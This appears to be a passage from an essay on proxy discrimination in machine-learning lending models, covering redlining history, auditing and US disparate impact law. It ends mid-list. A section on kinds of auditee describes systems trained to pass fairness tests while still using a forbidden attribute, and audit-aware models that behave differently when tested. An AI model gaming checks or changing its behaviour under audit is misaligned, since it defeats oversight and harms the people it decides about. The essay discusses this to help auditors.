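# Detecting Learned Systems That Use Forbidden Attributes Through Proxies

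## How a forbidden attribute returns through permitted data

Proxy discrimination is, roughly, the use of permitted information as a stand-in for information that a decision must not depend on. A lender that may not consider race can still consider postcodes, and where people of different races live in different places, a postcode carries much of the same information. The practice is older than computing. In redlining, financial firms refused to serve whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Machine learning has widened the problem because a learning system can arrive at stand-ins that no person chose or noticed. Lawyers, statisticians and computer scientists have devised many tests for proxy discrimination, which differ a good deal in what they prove.

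A forbidden attribute is a fact about a person or case that a decision must not depend on. Statutes define many of them. For the United States, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, course material from Stanford's MSE 125, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the exact list varies from one law to another. A proxy is a permitted feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about the forbidden attribute. Scholars disagree about when a correlated feature counts as a proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes the claim that postcode is a proxy for race in lending from the claim that a credit model uses postcode as a proxy for race. The first claim describes a correlation in the population, so it can be true even when the model ignores postcodes, while the second describes what the model does.

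The simplest remedy is to withhold the forbidden attribute from the decision-maker, a policy known as blindness or, among computer scientists, fairness through unawareness. A human loan officer who has met an applicant has already seen the applicant's race, and it is hard to show afterwards that the officer set it aside. With an algorithm, as Gillis (2022) points out in *The Input Fallacy*, a company can guarantee that the attribute never enters the model, and an inspector can check the list of inputs. But this guarantee does not cover the other inputs, which may still reveal the attribute.

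### A lender with two postcodes

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, in a town with two postcodes, North and South. Ninety percent of group A live in the North, and 90 percent of group B live in the South. In the lender's past records, 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B count as good risks, and within each group that share is the same in both postcodes. The law forbids the lender to consider group, so the lender deletes the group column and trains a model on the only remaining feature, postcode.

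| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A | 450 | 50 |
| Applicants from B | 50 | 450 |
| Good risks from A | 360 | 40 |
| Good risks from B | 25 | 225 |
| Share of good risks | 77% | 53% |
| Decision at a 60% threshold | approve all | refuse all |

The model's best prediction for each applicant is the average repayment rate in their postcode, which is 77 percent in the North and 53 percent in the South. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 60 percent, so everyone in the North gets a loan and no one in the South does. As a result, 90 percent of A and 10 percent of B get loans.

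The postcode predicts repayment only through its link to group. Members of A repay equally well on either side of town, and so do members of B, so a lender who knew an applicant's group would learn nothing more from the address. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use a similar check to distinguish proxy discrimination from an unlucky correlation. In proxy discrimination, the feature stops predicting once the analyst controls for the forbidden attribute. The rule also makes mistakes about individuals, refusing 225 good risks from B and 40 good risks from A who live in the South.

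The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two approval rates, is 80 percentage points, though the groups differ by only 30 points in the records. The threshold widens the gap. The model's average predictions differ modestly, at about 75 percent for A and 55 percent for B, but each decision depends only on which side of the threshold a person's prediction falls, regardless of how far. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) shows that even a calibrated score, one whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, can produce a wider gap in decisions than in the underlying outcomes.

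With the group column in place, the model would have predicted 80 percent for A and 50 percent for B, and the same threshold would have approved everyone in A and no one in B. Deleting the column cut the gap in approval rates from 100 points to 80, but it also lowered the share of correct decisions from 65 percent to 62. Höltgen and Oliver found a smaller loss of accuracy in real data. On two US census tasks and a Swiss employment dataset, leaving out sex, race or citizenship shrank the gap by between 15 and 80 percent, and accuracy never fell by as much as 1 percent. Blindness can therefore be useful, but a smaller gap does not show that the attribute has stopped operating through the other columns. The attribute can still drive the gap that remains, and in the lender's case it drives all of it.

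### No one has to intend it

The lender wanted accurate predictions and trained an optimizer, a learning system that adjusts itself to raise a score, whether or not it represents any intention. The system came to rely on the postcode because doing so raised the score, although nobody at the lender set out to sort applicants by group.

*Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, describes an imaginary start-up that predicts people's incomes from their genomes. DNA has no obvious connection with salary, but it encodes ancestry, which correlates with income in countries such as the United States. The predictor would therefore do better than guesswork by using ancestry, even though ancestry was not one of its inputs. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) had already observed that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even when no one knows of them or recognises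 them. In its example, months of online activity will probably still reveal a social-media user's sexual orientation after the fields for sex and "interested in" are deleted from the profile.

An operator may not realise that its model is using a forbidden attribute, as in an insurance example from Prince and Schwarcz. A life insurer trains a model to minimise future claims. The model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it tracks genetic risk, so the insurer is pricing on genetic information. The insurer may not know that the model uses group membership, or may know but not understand why membership predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz consider this outcome "virtually inevitable", but only if the forbidden attribute holds predictive information that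 the permitted data cannot supply more directly. If the lender in the example also had incomes and repayment histories that fully explained the difference between 80 percent and 50 percent, the postcode would not make the model more accurate.

### Many weak features in place of a strong one

The obvious next step is to delete the postcode as well, and lenders do something similar. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), by a researcher at the lender Upstart, describes institutions that keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and usually drop the ones they identify as proxies.

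Such lists deal with one feature at a time, but information about group can be spread across many features. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One visit is almost no evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such hints. In an idealised case, each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with the two averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing the group from one such feature succeeds 54 percent of the time. If the features vary independently within each group, *n* of them together give an accuracy of Φ(0.1√*n*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 84 percent with 100 features and 90 percent with about 165, as good as the postcode. Real features overlap, so it would take more of them, but none need look suspicious on a coloured list.

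Some features reveal a forbidden attribute mainly in combination. In an example from Tschantz, the language someone speaks at home is a much better sign that they are an immigrant when the country they live in is also known. Proxies in free text are even harder to remove because there is no column to delete. Sharma cites research in which language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone.

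The usual measure of how well ordinary data predicts a forbidden attribute is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The postcode in the lender's town would have an AUC of 0.90. Gillis used a well-known set of Boston mortgage applications to predict two attributes that US credit law protects, using only the remaining variables. Her AUC was 0.84 for age (above or below the local median) and 0.90 for marital status. Those variables were mostly traditional lending data, and she expects richer data to predict the attributes more accurately.

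Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran the same exercise on seven datasets common in fairness research. The results ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in US census employment data, which is not very far above guessing, to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. Withholding the attribute therefore hides it much better in some datasets than in others. A few of the high figures are less striking than they look. The score for sex was 0.93 in the Adult income data, for example, but one column in that dataset includes the values "husband" and "wife".

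A model also does not necessarily use an attribute that a predictor can recover. In another experiment, Ceccon and colleagues changed favourable training labels to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group only, and trained models without the group column. They then measured, on clean data, how much more often each model recognised deserving cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. A model that could not tell the groups apart would have spread the damage across both. In the Adult data, where sex is easy to recover, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.55 when they flipped every favourable label in the disadvantaged group. In the census employment data, it rose only from 0.05 to 0.09, and the advantaged group suffered too. So where the remaining columns revealed the group, the models learned to treat the groups differently, reproducing the prejudice in the training labels. The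 lender's 80 and 50 percent also come from past records, which may be just as biased.

Computer scientists call permitted data that reveal a forbidden attribute redundant encodings. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) cites them as the reason that unawareness, or withholding the attribute itself, is ineffective. Deleting all of them is rarely practical because, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains, drawing on the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, criteria that matter to a decision are often also proxies, and withholding them makes every decision less accurate. For example, the length of a credit history helps predict repayment but also correlates with age.

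### Auditors and their access

Inspecting the input list cannot settle whether a system's decisions depend on the forbidden attribute, so someone has to test the system. Whoever runs the test is called the auditor, and the system being tested, or its operator, is called the auditee.

Auditors work with different degrees of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and the history of development. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues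 that audits should have at least black-box access.

Either kind of audit would show that the two-postcode lender's decisions depend on postcode. A black-box auditor can submit two applications that differ only in postcode and see the decision change, and a white-box auditor can read the rule. But showing that postcode stands in for group membership also requires data on who lives where, which auditors often lack even when they have complete access to the model. Sharma notes that lenders rarely observe group membership and usually estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses.

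### Three kinds of auditee

How far an auditor can trust a test result also depends on whether the audited system was under pressure to hide its use of a proxy. The lender's model was under no such pressure, and it uses a proxy because the proxy predicts well. A test can still miss the proxy because the sample is too small or the auditor looked at the wrong feature. Such misses are accidental, and more data or a more thorough search will usually fix them.

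Proxy use is harder to detect when training penalised whatever the test detects, because the system may have learned to pass while still using the attribute. Suppose the regulator flags any single feature that predicts group too well, and the lender builds a penalty for flags into training. Training then favours any solution that predicts well without raising a flag, such as one that uses 165 weak features, and the resulting system passes the test while lending much as it did before.

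This can happen without bad faith. Sharma proposes a test that finds the values of a feature at which group members are most concentrated, and then trains an "adjuster" to alter the feature until that concentration falls. In experiments on synthetic data, every flagged feature passed the test after adjustment. Where the feature had been a strong predictor, it kept between 68 and 90 percent of what it had added to the accuracy of a later model. Two other columns in the same data were jointly related to group, but the test flagged neither. Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with single features, and within that limit it worked as intended. But once a system has trained on a test, passing it is evidence about the quantity the test measures and very little else.

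The third kind is the audit-aware auditee, a model or operator that can recognise an audit and behave differently during it. The lender could apply a clean rule to applications that look like the regulator's and the postcode rule to all the others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as a strength of black-box audits that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is reasonable for the first two kinds of auditee, but an audit-aware one may behave differently once the audit is over. White-box access makes such switching harder, provided that the operator hands over the same model it runs. A system can belong to both of the last two kinds if it has trained against a test and can also recognise when someone is applying it.

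Any test should therefore be judged on whether it detects the use of a forbidden attribute in each of these three cases, and on what access it needs to do so. An outsider can compare the two-postcode lender's approval rates, 90 percent against 10 percent, and have enough reason to suspect it, as long as the lender has not prepared for the comparison.

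## Redlining: how neighbourhood stood in for race

Redlining is unusually well documented. In the 1930s, officials of two new federal agencies graded American neighbourhoods for mortgage risk and recorded the residents' race as one of their reasons. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought failing mortgages from private lenders and refinanced them on easier terms. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured private lenders' loans but made none itself. In return, the lenders had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller deposits than usual. Both agencies stood to lose money if houses fell in value, so they wanted to predict which neighbourhoods would decline.

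### Race in the official instructions

Between 1935 and 1940 the HOLC mapped 239 cities. Its agents consulted local brokers and appraisers and graded each neighbourhood A (green), B (blue), C (yellow) or D (red). On the accompanying forms, some agents wrote down how much race had affected the grade. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) gives the example of an agent who wrote that part of Tacoma, Washington, might have been a "low yellow" without its Black and foreign-born families. A form from Berkeley, California, transcribed in Who Built America?'s *Redlining Maps of the Bay Area*, covers an area where a survey had counted 25 Black and 32 Asian families. The agent thought part of it good enough for "High Yellow" on other grounds, but classed the whole area as hazardous, the D grade. These agents recorded how the same houses might have been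 graded with different residents, which auditors of later systems have had to find out by experiment.

The Federal Housing Administration wrote race into its general instructions for valuing property. Its underwriting manual (Federal Housing Administration, 1936) told valuators to check whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived near a property and to predict whether the location would be "invaded by such groups". A high rating required protection against such an invasion, which could come from hills, parks, college campuses, busy roads or deed restrictions that barred occupancy "except by the race for which they are intended". The *Underwriting Manual* (Federal Housing Administration, 1938) also warned against neighbourhoods whose children had to attend school with "an incompatible racial element". It gave a lower rating to a borrower who bought a home among a "class or race of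 people" likely to weaken his attachment to the property.

The government sold the FHA's 1938 manual to the public for 75 cents, so critics could quote the policy against the agency. The Amsterdam News, a Black newspaper in New York, printed long extracts from the paragraph on racial groups, according to Black Quotidian, a digital history of the African-American press. *An American Dilemma*, a 1944 study of American race relations, cited the manual's language as evidence that the FHA had adopted private lenders' policy of segregation.

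Most of these rules applied to places. An underwriter could follow them without asking an applicant's race, and they also counted against a white buyer in a Black district. They still kept out Black applicants, because segregation had tied race so closely to location. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) found in *The HOLC Maps* that in nine of the ten largest US cities, more than 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in areas that the HOLC graded D. Yet 92 percent of the homeowners in those areas were white. A lender who refused every application from a D area would therefore have shut out almost all Black owners, along with at least eleven white owners for each Black one. The grade was a poor guide to any individual's race. A proxy can exclude nearly a whole group even if it is far less accurate than the postcode in the earlier two-postcode example, which identified group correctly nine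 times in ten.

### The dispute over the maps

For decades, historians treated the HOLC maps as a main cause of later lending discrimination. Kenneth Jackson, who drew attention to the maps around 1980, argued that private lenders had seen and followed them. Economists who have since tried to measure the maps' effects disagree about what they were.

Aaronson and colleagues studied 149 cities, comparing census data for quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of the HOLC's boundaries. The agents drew many boundaries where neighbourhoods already differed, so a simple comparison would mislead. In 1930, before the maps existed, the Black share of the population was already 6.2 percentage points higher on the D side of borders between C and D areas. To estimate what would have happened without the maps, the researchers laid a grid over each city and used grid lines that did not coincide with HOLC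 boundaries. They gave most weight to the lines whose gaps and trends up to 1930 were similar to those at the actual boundaries.

By 1970 the gap at the real boundaries had grown to 11.3 points, while the gap at the comparison lines had vanished. Relative to 1930, the difference between the two gaps was 11.1 points in 1970 and about 2 points by 2010. Homeownership, house values and rents also fell behind on the lower-graded side. The boundaries between B and C areas showed similar effects, although almost no Black residents lived on either side of them in 1930. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps could account for 15 to 30 percent of the differences between C and D neighbourhoods in Black population share and homeownership from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 percent of the difference in house values.

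Only 5.1 of the 11.1 points come from the gap widening at the real boundaries. The rest come from the gap closing at the comparison lines, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the real gaps would have closed too. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues object that this assumption fails if the estate agents had correctly identified neighbourhoods with different trends, and their data suggest that the agents often had. Using almost 300,000 addresses, they found that house values just inside the D areas were already 9 percent lower in 1930 and fell further behind over the decade. They calculate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in D areas. Most Black families lived deep inside districts that would have received a D for their poverty and housing alone, conditions that earlier discrimination had helped to create.

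Aaronson and colleagues ran two further tests that do not rely on their assumptions about the comparison lines. The first uses only the boundaries that were least likely under their statistical model, such as a street that an agent may have chosen just to close off a shape on the map. Across these boundaries, there was almost no racial gap before the maps and a gap of 9.1 points by 1970. The second uses the HOLC's decision to map only cities of at least 40,000 people. In 1930, homeownership was 48 percent in 27 mapped cities just above that size and 46 percent in 26 unmapped cities just below it. By 1980, it was 55 percent in the mapped cities and 58 percent in the others. This comparison does not depend on where agents drew the boundaries, but it covers few cities, all of them small.

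The rival account is based on actual loans and their timing. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) collected records of more than 16,000 loans that the HOLC made or the FHA insured in three cities, and plotted them on the maps that the HOLC later drew.

| | Homeowners living in D areas | HOLC loans in D areas | FHA-insured loans in D areas |
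|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.4% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Peoria | 29.8% | 19.4% | 2.2% |
| Greensboro | 18.6% | 17.1% | 1.2% |

The HOLC lent widely in the areas it would later colour red, and it had made about 90 percent of its loans before it began mapping. The FHA avoided those areas from the start. It had insured more than 700 loans in Baltimore before the HOLC's first known map of the city, and the pattern of its insurance barely changed afterwards. In Greensboro, which had about 1,300 Black homeowners by 1940, Fishback and colleagues found one FHA-insured loan to a Black borrower. In Peoria they found none.

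Baltimore had 25 of these loans. Eleven went to residents of Morgan Park, a prosperous suburban district that a Black college had developed. The district met the FHA manual's standard of racial stability because covenants restricted it to Black residents and its streets did not connect to the white neighbourhood next door. These loans suggest that the FHA would occasionally insure Black borrowers if they lived in segregated Black neighbourhoods.

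The FHA had its own data and did not need the HOLC's maps. In January 1935 it published an analysis of Peoria covering all 1,167 of the city's blocks, with 20 maps of risk factors. Its chief housing economist, Homer Hoyt, suggested using rents to judge neighbourhoods where such surveys did not exist. Baltimore had no block data until 1940, yet the FHA's lending there was just as restrictive. Fishback and colleagues infer that its underwriters were using rents or some other stand-in for such data, which would mean they were using one proxy to estimate another.

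The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The FHA drew its own maps, and in Chicago, where a copy survives, 82 percent of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both agencies' maps. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates combine the effects of both agencies wherever the boundaries coincide. The FHA may therefore be largely responsible for the growing gaps at the red lines. The comparison of cities above and below 40,000 people is harder to explain that way, unless the FHA also changed its practice at that size. Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, know of no evidence that it did.

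They used the same threshold with a different method. They trained a model on census records to predict HOLC grades, and it correctly graded more than 90 percent of the neighbourhoods held back for testing. They then used the model to draw maps for the smaller cities that never had them, and compared neighbourhoods that received a grade with neighbourhoods that would have received the same one. The maps lowered property values in D areas until the early 1980s but have no detectable effect today. In the journal version of their paper, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) call the ways the maps could have affected where lenders lent "likely quite limited", which leaves room for some effect. The loan records show that the FHA was the more important federal redliner, and the threshold studies suggest that the HOLC's maps also did some harm.

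### Records the lender did not control

Researchers took so long to establish where the FHA had insured loans because the agency destroyed its records of loan locations. In its first decades, it also did not publish the race of its borrowers or their locations within cities. It destroyed its neighbourhood maps too, after a lawsuit in 1969. Fishback and colleagues did find one trace in the National Archives, an FHA map of Greensboro with an unexplained red line pencilled across it. Nearly every FHA-insured loan in the city was on one side of the line.

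The researchers reconstructed the rest from county land records. Counties keep a copy of every mortgage so that later buyers can check whether a property is free of debt, and the FHA had no control over those copies. To find the borrowers' race, the researchers matched names and addresses to the census. They matched 66 to 78 percent of FHA borrowers, depending on the city, and so could establish the pattern of lending without any FHA documents.

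The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibited racial discrimination in home lending, which gave private lenders that still discriminated good reason to keep race out of their paperwork. In 1975 Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which required many lenders to report the number and total value of the mortgages they made in each census tract, a district of a few thousand people. Lenders still supplied the data, but they reported transactions rather than reasons, and anyone could compare the figures with the census.

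In "The Color of Money", a 1988 series for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Bill Dedman examined about 109,000 loans that Atlanta's banks and savings institutions had made between 1981 and 1986. He compared middle-income neighbourhoods that differed in race and found that the white neighbourhoods received about five times as many loans, relative to the number of houses, as the Black ones. Because the neighbourhoods had similar incomes, poverty could not easily explain the difference. But the data recorded only completed loans, so bankers could reply that fewer people in Black neighbourhoods had applied to them, or that buyers there had gone to mortgage companies instead.

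Answering that reply required data on applications. In 1989 Congress expanded HMDA so that lenders also had to report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether they had approved the loan. The first figures, for 1990, showed lenders refusing Black applicants at more than twice the rate of white ones. Lenders could now reply that the figures left out credit histories, existing debts and the size of the deposit, any of which might justify a refusal.

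### The Boston Fed study

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked local lenders for the missing information. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996; first circulated in 1992), it requested 38 further facts about each application. The request covered all of the roughly 1,200 applications that Black and Hispanic people had made in the Boston area in 1990, and a random sample of about 3,300 from white applicants. Gillis later used these Boston applications.

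In the Boston sample, lenders refused 28 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 percent of white applicants. Controlling for credit history, debts, income, the property and other factors reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. Differences in the applications therefore accounted statistically for more than half of the gap, but a Black or Hispanic applicant was still considerably more likely to be refused than a white applicant with the same recorded finances.

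Critics of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study attacked its data. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, pointed to implausible entries, such as interest rates far from market rates, and argued that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they corrected for such problems. Other economists cleaned the data in different ways and still found an effect of race. Carr and Megbolugbe (1993), in *The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston Study on Mortgage Lending Revisited*, removed the inconsistent records and reached much the same result as the original study.

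The survey had asked lenders whether each applicant's credit history met their guidelines, and some critics wanted to control for the answer, which made the effect of race much smaller. Browne and Tootell (1995), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston: A Response to the Critics*, objected that lenders had answered after making their decisions. A lender that had refused someone might well record afterwards that the person fell short, so controlling for the answer could remove the discrimination that the study was trying to measure. Ross and Yinger (2002), in *The Color of Credit*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that the criticisms did not overturn the finding. This seems right for data errors, since random mistakes usually blur a pattern rather than create one, but it is harder to rule out that some unrecorded fact about applicants explains the result.

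The Boston data also let Tootell (1996), in *Redlining in Boston*, separate the effect of the applicant's race from that of the neighbourhood's racial make-up, which tract totals had combined. He found that the neighbourhood's racial make-up made no clear difference to refusals once he had accounted for the applicant's own race and finances. He suggested that lenders might be leaving the screening of neighbourhoods to private mortgage insurers. In data without the applicant's race, the same refusals would have looked like redlining, because Black applicants mostly wanted to buy in Black neighbourhoods.

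### Recent cases

A lender can also avoid a neighbourhood by not seeking applications from it. Its refusal rates may then look equal, because the people it has discouraged do not appear in them. Recent US redlining cases have therefore concentrated on where a lender looks for business. Investigators use HMDA data to find lenders of similar size in the same market and compare the share of each one's applications that comes from mostly Black or Hispanic tracts. If people in those tracts were not buying homes, every lender's share would be low.

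In January 2023 the US Justice Department used this kind of evidence against City National Bank in Los Angeles. According to its complaint, comparable lenders received more than six times as many applications as City National in the county's majority-Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Over 20 years, the bank had opened or acquired 11 branches, only one of them in such a neighbourhood. City National disputed the allegations but agreed to settle for more than $31 million.

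The case against Trident Mortgage, a lender in the Philadelphia area, combined similar comparisons with emails in which staff had exchanged racist remarks. The Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged in 2022 that nearly all of Trident's offices were in majority-white neighbourhoods and that its competitors drew far more applications from other neighbourhoods. Trident also settled, so neither case tested the statistics at trial. The City National complaint shows that regulators will act without openly racist messages, but if every lender in a city avoids the same neighbourhoods, comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

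### What a model would not leave behind

For the lender with two postcodes, the only evidence is the training data, the model and the record of who received a loan. There is no manual, appraisers' forms or emails about group membership. If the lender reports under a law like HMDA, an outsider could compare its refusals in each postcode with census figures on who lives there, without relying on the lender's account of its reasons.

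Still, the land records are much stronger evidence when read with the FHA's manual, in which the agency told valuators to consider race directly. That instruction makes it untenable to argue that the agency was choosing new and expensive houses and that race played no part. The land records alone would leave room for that argument. They establish that the agency avoided Black neighbourhoods, but the FHA also had instructions to revive the building industry, most new houses stood on the edges of cities, and the typical borrower's house in the three cities was worth more than about three quarters of the owner-occupied homes there. Without the manual, historians would be left arguing about omitted variables, as economists did over Boston.

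An auditor of a model usually has no such document, and a lender's explanation of its own model is a weak substitute. Like the Boston lenders' answers about their guidelines, it comes after the decision and from the party under suspicion. But an auditor can test a model more precisely than anyone could test an FHA underwriter. Civil-rights groups have long sent pairs of testers with matching finances to the same lender, but no two people are identical, and a loan officer's judgement may vary from day to day. An auditor can avoid both problems by giving a model two applications that match in everything but the postcode.

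## Disparate impact: judging a rule by its effects

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule is unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever its maker intended. A plaintiff can therefore sometimes win without proving that a lender refused people because of their race, which is what economists debated in the Boston mortgage data. The more familiar claim is disparate treatment, in which someone treats people differently because of a protected attribute. Outcomes are easier to observe than motives, so disparate impact looks well suited to learned models, whose workings may be obscure even to their builders. Since 2025, however, the federal government has been withdrawing the doctrine wherever it can.

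### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited this from July 2, 1965. The company already required a high-school diploma for most of the better jobs, and on that day it also began requiring new applicants for those jobs to pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case involving the same tests, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed.

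An appeals court found no discriminatory purpose behind these requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court did not overturn that finding but ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity." Employees who had neither a diploma nor a test score were doing the same jobs satisfactorily, so the company could not show that its requirements measured anyone's ability to do the work.

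In 1989 the Court weakened the doctrine by requiring employers only to offer some evidence of a business reason, which the workers then had to disprove. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act, and made employers prove necessity.

The Court has extended the doctrine to only some anti-discrimination laws. It checks each statute for wording about the effects of an action as well as the actor's motives, as the CFPB explained in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The most recent extension came in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit complained that Texas was granting tax credits for low-income housing mainly in Black inner-city areas and too rarely in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four,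 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also told judges to dismiss any claim that shows a statistical gap but no policy that caused it. When the case went back to Dallas, the non-profit lost because it had not identified a specific practice that produced the pattern.

### How a case proceeds

A disparate impact case can have three steps, with the burden of proof moving between the parties:

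1. The plaintiff identifies a practice and proves that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as choosing people who can do the job or repay the loan.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

Courts in housing cases have disagreed about which side bears the final burden of proof, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026).

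The first step is easy against the lender with two postcodes, because the practice is the postcode rule and it approves nine times as many people from group A as from group B. The lender would reply, truthfully, that postcode predicts repayment. Almost any learned model can be defended this way, because training keeps whatever predicts the outcome. Barocas and Selbst made this point in their 2016 article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. The availability of this defence is probably the doctrine's most serious weakness against such models.

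The lender's defence is odd here because the postcode predicts repayment only by tracking group. If the lender had used group itself, accuracy would not have been a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not charge female employees more for their pensions, even though women live longer on average. A judge might reject the lender's defence for the same reason, but the plaintiff would first need repayment records for each group within each postcode.

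The parties would then argue about alternatives. The lender's 60 percent threshold makes sense if, say, a good loan earns $2,000 and a bad one loses $3,000, because at a 60 percent chance of repayment the expected gain equals the expected loss. On those figures, the lender's options compare as follows.

| Rule | A approved | B approved | Correct decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide by group (illegal) | 100% | 0% | 65% | $500,000 |
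| Decide by postcode | 90% | 10% | 62% | $425,000 |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 65% | $250,000 |

Approving everyone removes the gap and makes more correct decisions than the postcode rule, but it costs the lender $175,000. Whether it counts as a workable alternative depends on what the lender is entitled to maximise. Until 2026, under the official commentary on federal credit rules, a lender could justify a practice only if its need could not "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. (The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reprints the wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.) The lender would argue that $250,000 does not meet its need as well as $425,000, and I suspect most judges would agree.

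A plaintiff could make a stronger case by proposing a model that uses incomes and repayment histories, which might leave the lender unable to justify using the postcode. But usually only the lender has the data needed to build such a model.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for employment: they would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Analysts often apply the same threshold to lending. The two-postcode lender approves 10 percent of B and 90 percent of A, a ratio of about 0.11. To reach four-fifths without changing A's rate, it would have to approve 72 percent of B.

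The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. Suppose a small lender approves nine of ten applicants from A and six of ten from B. The ratio is 0.67, well below the threshold. But if the lender had chosen 15 of the 20 applicants at random, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 30 percent of the time. With so few applicants, the ratio is weak evidence of disparate impact.

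A significance test deals with this by comparing the gap with the amount of variation that chance would produce. For approval rates *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> among *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> applicants, with an overall approval rate of *p*, the usual statistic is

*z* = (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)].

In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested that chance is a doubtful explanation for a result more than two or three standard deviations from the expected value. The two-postcode lender's result is 25 standard deviations from it.

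Significance alone can mislead in the other direction. If a bank approves 50 percent of 100,000 applicants from A and 49 percent of 100,000 from B, the difference has a *z* of about 4.5. It is almost certainly not chance, but it is very small, with a ratio of 0.98. This is why the 1978 guidelines told agencies to consider size and significance together.

In the Boston figures, how large the disparity looks depends on the choice of measure. Lenders approved 72 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 90 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But they refused Black and Hispanic applicants at almost three times the rate of white applicants, and the gap between the groups was more than ten standard errors.

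### Choosing a proxy on purpose

Someone who picks a neutral feature in order to exclude a group commits disparate treatment, and the feature's neutrality is no defence. Early in the twentieth century, Oklahoma required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted anyone whose ancestors had been entitled to vote on January 1, 1866, when almost no Black Americans could. The law did not mention race, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1915 because nobody could suggest another reason for choosing that date.

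Few operators leave such obvious evidence. Judges can also infer intent from a decision's history, departures from normal procedure and the outcomes. But a learned model gives them little evidence of intent, as at the two-postcode lender, where no person chose the postcode.

Suppose the lender's managers later discover what the model is doing and keep it because it makes money. Knowing about the harm is not the same as intending it. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans that everyone knew would favour men. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. That was a constitutional case, and statutes may set a lower bar. Under the Court's definition, the managers could keep using the model without discriminatory purpose, but they would still be open to a disparate impact claim.

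### The case for using it on opaque models

The argument for applying the doctrine to learned models has these premises:

1. A model can discriminate through proxies that nobody intended or noticed.
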